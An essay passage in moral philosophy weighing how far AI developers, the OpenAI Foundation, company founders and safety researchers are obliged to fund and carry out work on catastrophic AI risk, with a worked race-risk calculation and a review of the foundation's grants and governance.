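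Murphy's view gives the wrong answer when help is urgent and easy. If two children are drowning and the only other bystander walks away, Murphy's principle seems to let the remaining adult save one child and leave the other. Murphy can say that doing so would show a terrible character, but most people would say it was also wrong. Singer's view, by contrast, would leave people with almost no life of their own, which may lead many of them to ignore it.

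Neither worry fully applies to institutions. A foundation has no life of its own to protect, so Singer's principle can't be too demanding for it, and Murphy's can't limit its sacrifice because it makes none. Its trustees hold the money for others, so they already owe all of it to charitable purposes and can choose only which ones and when. Companies and states are different because their shareholders, customers and taxpayers bear the cost and could complain of doing more than their share.

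### Whether a developer may point to its rivals

A developer's main duty is not to endanger people, and one company's recklessness doesn't entitle another to be reckless, just as a driver can't defend drunk driving by showing that other drivers are drunk. Developers often say that they can't do more for safety while their rivals do less. This resembles Murphy's argument, but Murphy's limit applies to duties to aid people, not to the duty not to endanger them.

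Rivals' behaviour can still change which action is safest. If all the other cars are going at 80 miles an hour, driving at 40 may cause a crash. A developer could similarly argue that falling behind would let someone more careless shape the future.

Unlike an appeal to fairness, this claim depends on numbers. Suppose a developer's model would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 20% chance, and the developer has a 60% chance of finishing first. If only the first model matters, the overall risk is

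0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%

More safety work would lower the developer's own risk from 5% to 3% but slow it down. If its chance of finishing first fell to 55%, the overall risk would drop to 10.65%, so it should do the work. If its chance fell to 50%, the overall risk would rise to 11.5%. Being slowed down excuses the developer from the work only if the work lowers its chance of finishing first by more than about seven percentage points.

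A modest increase in safety research seems unlikely to slow a developer much, since doubling the safety share in Gan's model delays it by only about 18 days. There is also reason to distrust the developer's own estimates. If each of two rivals believes it is the careful one, both will cut their safety work, believing this is better for the world, and at least one will be wrong. A company that offers this excuse should at least show its estimates to outsiders.

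### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has nearly every kind of duty because it gives money away, controls a company that creates risk, and has made public promises. On paper, it is also the richest charity in the United States.

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compares the mission statements in the tax filings of OpenAI's nonprofit. The filings for 2022 and 2023 described the aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. Gioino writes that every earlier filing contained "safely", but in her own transcripts the filings before 2022 mention only building or deploying "safe" AI. The current statement doesn't mention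 safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, says this will make it hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety.

By the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI and rights to about $26.8 billion more, according to the New York Times report in Slashdot. OpenAI put the equity at about 26% of the company. Beaty (2026) reports in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* that the agreement with regulators left the nonprofit's board in charge of the business. Gioino therefore confuses ownership with control in concluding that the foundation gave up 74% of its control.

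The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the arrangement in October 2025. Delaware's conditions let the foundation's safety committee stop a model's release. They also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security.

The foundation's power over OpenAI may matter more than its grants. A decision to delay a model could easily lower the company's value by 1%, which would cost the foundation about $1.7 billion on paper, more than its grantmaking goal for its first year. A board that measured its success by the foundation's wealth would have a strong reason not to use its safety powers, which is why Delaware's condition is important.

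#### What it has approved and paid

OpenAI's nonprofit gave little away for years. Beaty reports that its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI created its for-profit arm, and that it granted $7.6 million in 2024. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* quotes Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, calling those first grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money". A slow start is partly excusable because the foundation's wealth is mostly in shares.

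According to 凤凰网, the foundation had approved $1 billion by early December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million of it. Only part of the $1 billion has a public breakdown.

| Programme | Amount | Stage | Aimed at catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First life sciences grants | $100m | Announced April 2026 | No |
| People-First AI Fund, first round | $50m | Awarded from December 2025 | No |
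| People-First AI Fund, second round | $50m | Awarded October 2026 | No |
| City services, with the Rockefeller Foundation | $50m between the partners | Announced October 2026 | No |
| AI resilience | Over $130m | Being finalised in June 2026 | Partly |

The People-First AI Fund's first round paid $40.5 million to 208 community groups and added $9.5 million for health and journalism organisations, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Nearly 3,000 groups had applied. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 second-round recipients and says they may use any company's AI tools or none. The Rockefeller Foundation describes the cities programme as an open call for AI projects in areas such as public health. These may all be good causes, but they have little to do with whether humanity survives advanced AI.

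#### What its charter and promises require

Neither the mission nor the promise of $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience specifies how to divide the money. Taylor, the foundation's chair, describes the mission as having two sides, using AI to solve hard problems and preparing society for the challenges it brings, but sets no share for either. Because the board could put nine-tenths of the money into either disease research or AI safety and stay within the foundation's charitable purposes, the split is a matter of imperfect duty.

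The promise narrows that latitude a little because it names two causes. The foundation would break it by spending the whole $25 billion on one of them, or by counting grants to arts groups towards the total. But the promise has no date, so nobody can show that the foundation is late. At $1 billion a year, the money would take 25 years to spend, even if every dollar went to the two causes.

Waiting too long can breach even an imperfect duty. Someone who means to help a sick friend "at some point" has failed if the friend dies first. Disease research will still be useful in 25 years, but much of the money for AI safety will be useless if it arrives after transformative AI, so the foundation can spend more slowly on disease research than on AI safety. Spending half the $25 billion on AI resilience over five years would mean $2.5 billion a year, more than all the philanthropic budgets for catastrophic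 risk in 2026 combined. Organisations probably couldn't absorb that much at once, so it would be reasonable to increase spending gradually, but hard to defend paying the money in 25 equal instalments.

The foundation's control of OpenAI is another reason to favour AI resilience. Curing Alzheimer's disease would be purely charitable, but protecting people from advanced AI is partly OpenAI's obligation, and the foundation should put that obligation ahead of charity.

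The OpenAI Foundation's board should use its control of OpenAI to make the company pay for the safety of its own products, rather than funding that work through grants. If the company spends $100 million on making its models safer and its value falls by the same amount, the foundation loses about $26 million and the other shareholders lose $74 million. If the foundation makes a $100 million grant for the same work, it pays the full amount. The board should keep the grants for work that the company can't credibly do, such as independent tests of OpenAI's models, and for risks that OpenAI didn't create.

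The OpenAI Foundation has started to build the expertise this needs. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board in September 2026. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the foundation's AI resilience programme. Zaremba's knowledge of OpenAI is useful, but people with fewer ties to the company should decide on any grant to test its models.

### What founders and staff have pledged

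People who became rich from AI companies have made large personal pledges to give money away. Anthropic's co-founders have promised 80% of their wealth. The company's staff have pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company will match, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Sam Altman signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away most of one's wealth, in 2024, and Elon Musk signed it in 2012.

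These promises bind people to different degrees. The Giving Pledge has no legal force and lets signatories delay giving until they die. A donor who moves shares into a charitable account can't take them back, but can wait years before recommending a charity.

Anthropic's donation match also means that staff partly direct other people's money. In its early years, the company offered to add three dollars of shares for each dollar an employee gave, on up to half of the employee's equity. Later hires could get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. If an early employee with $10 million of shares gave $5 million, charity would receive $20 million. The other $15 million would come from the company's shareholders, whose stakes would shrink slightly.

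None of the pledges commits the money to reducing catastrophic risk. A founder with $5 billion who pledges to give away 80% could keep his word by giving all $4 billion to universities. As aid, that would be generous, and on Murphy's view it would exceed almost any fair share. But founders also helped to create the risk and still have a say over it, so their gifts can't replace careful decisions at work. A founder who gives $400 million to AI safety but votes to release a model whose risk exceeds the acceptable limit has still done wrong.

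### Whether safety staff discharge their employer's duty

A company can keep its models safe only through the people who work for it, so safety researchers help it meet its duty, but their work alone isn't enough. If a team finds a serious flaw and the company releases the model anyway, the company has endangered the public even though the researchers did their job. The Superalignment team was in a similar position when OpenAI's leaders refused its requests for chips. Its members could do the research, but they couldn't supply the computing power the company had promised.

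Whether safety work meets an employee's own duty to aid is a separate question, and the answer depends on how that duty is measured. Under Singer's principle, what matters is how much good she does compared with what would happen without her. If the next applicant would do the job 90% as well, she adds only the remaining tenth, though that may still be valuable. Murphy measures her share by what she gives up. A researcher who leaves a $500,000 salary for $250,000 at a nonprofit sacrifices a lot, while one who does similar work at a developer for full pay sacrifices nothing and still owes her share in some other form.

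A safety researcher's work could make things worse if her team's good reputation reassures customers and regulators about a company that ignores the team's advice. She has to judge this by whether the company has ever delayed or changed a model because of what the team found, not by the quality of her own research.

The more authority people have in an institution, the more of its duty falls on them. List and Pettit distinguish the responsibility of those who design a group, those who belong to it and those who act on its behalf. A junior researcher is mostly a member, and she should report her findings accurately and refuse to sign a safety claim she believes is false. An executive who sets the compute budget designs the conditions under which everyone else works, and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can help to stop a release. If they fail to use that power, they can't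 excuse themselves by saying that safety was another team's job.
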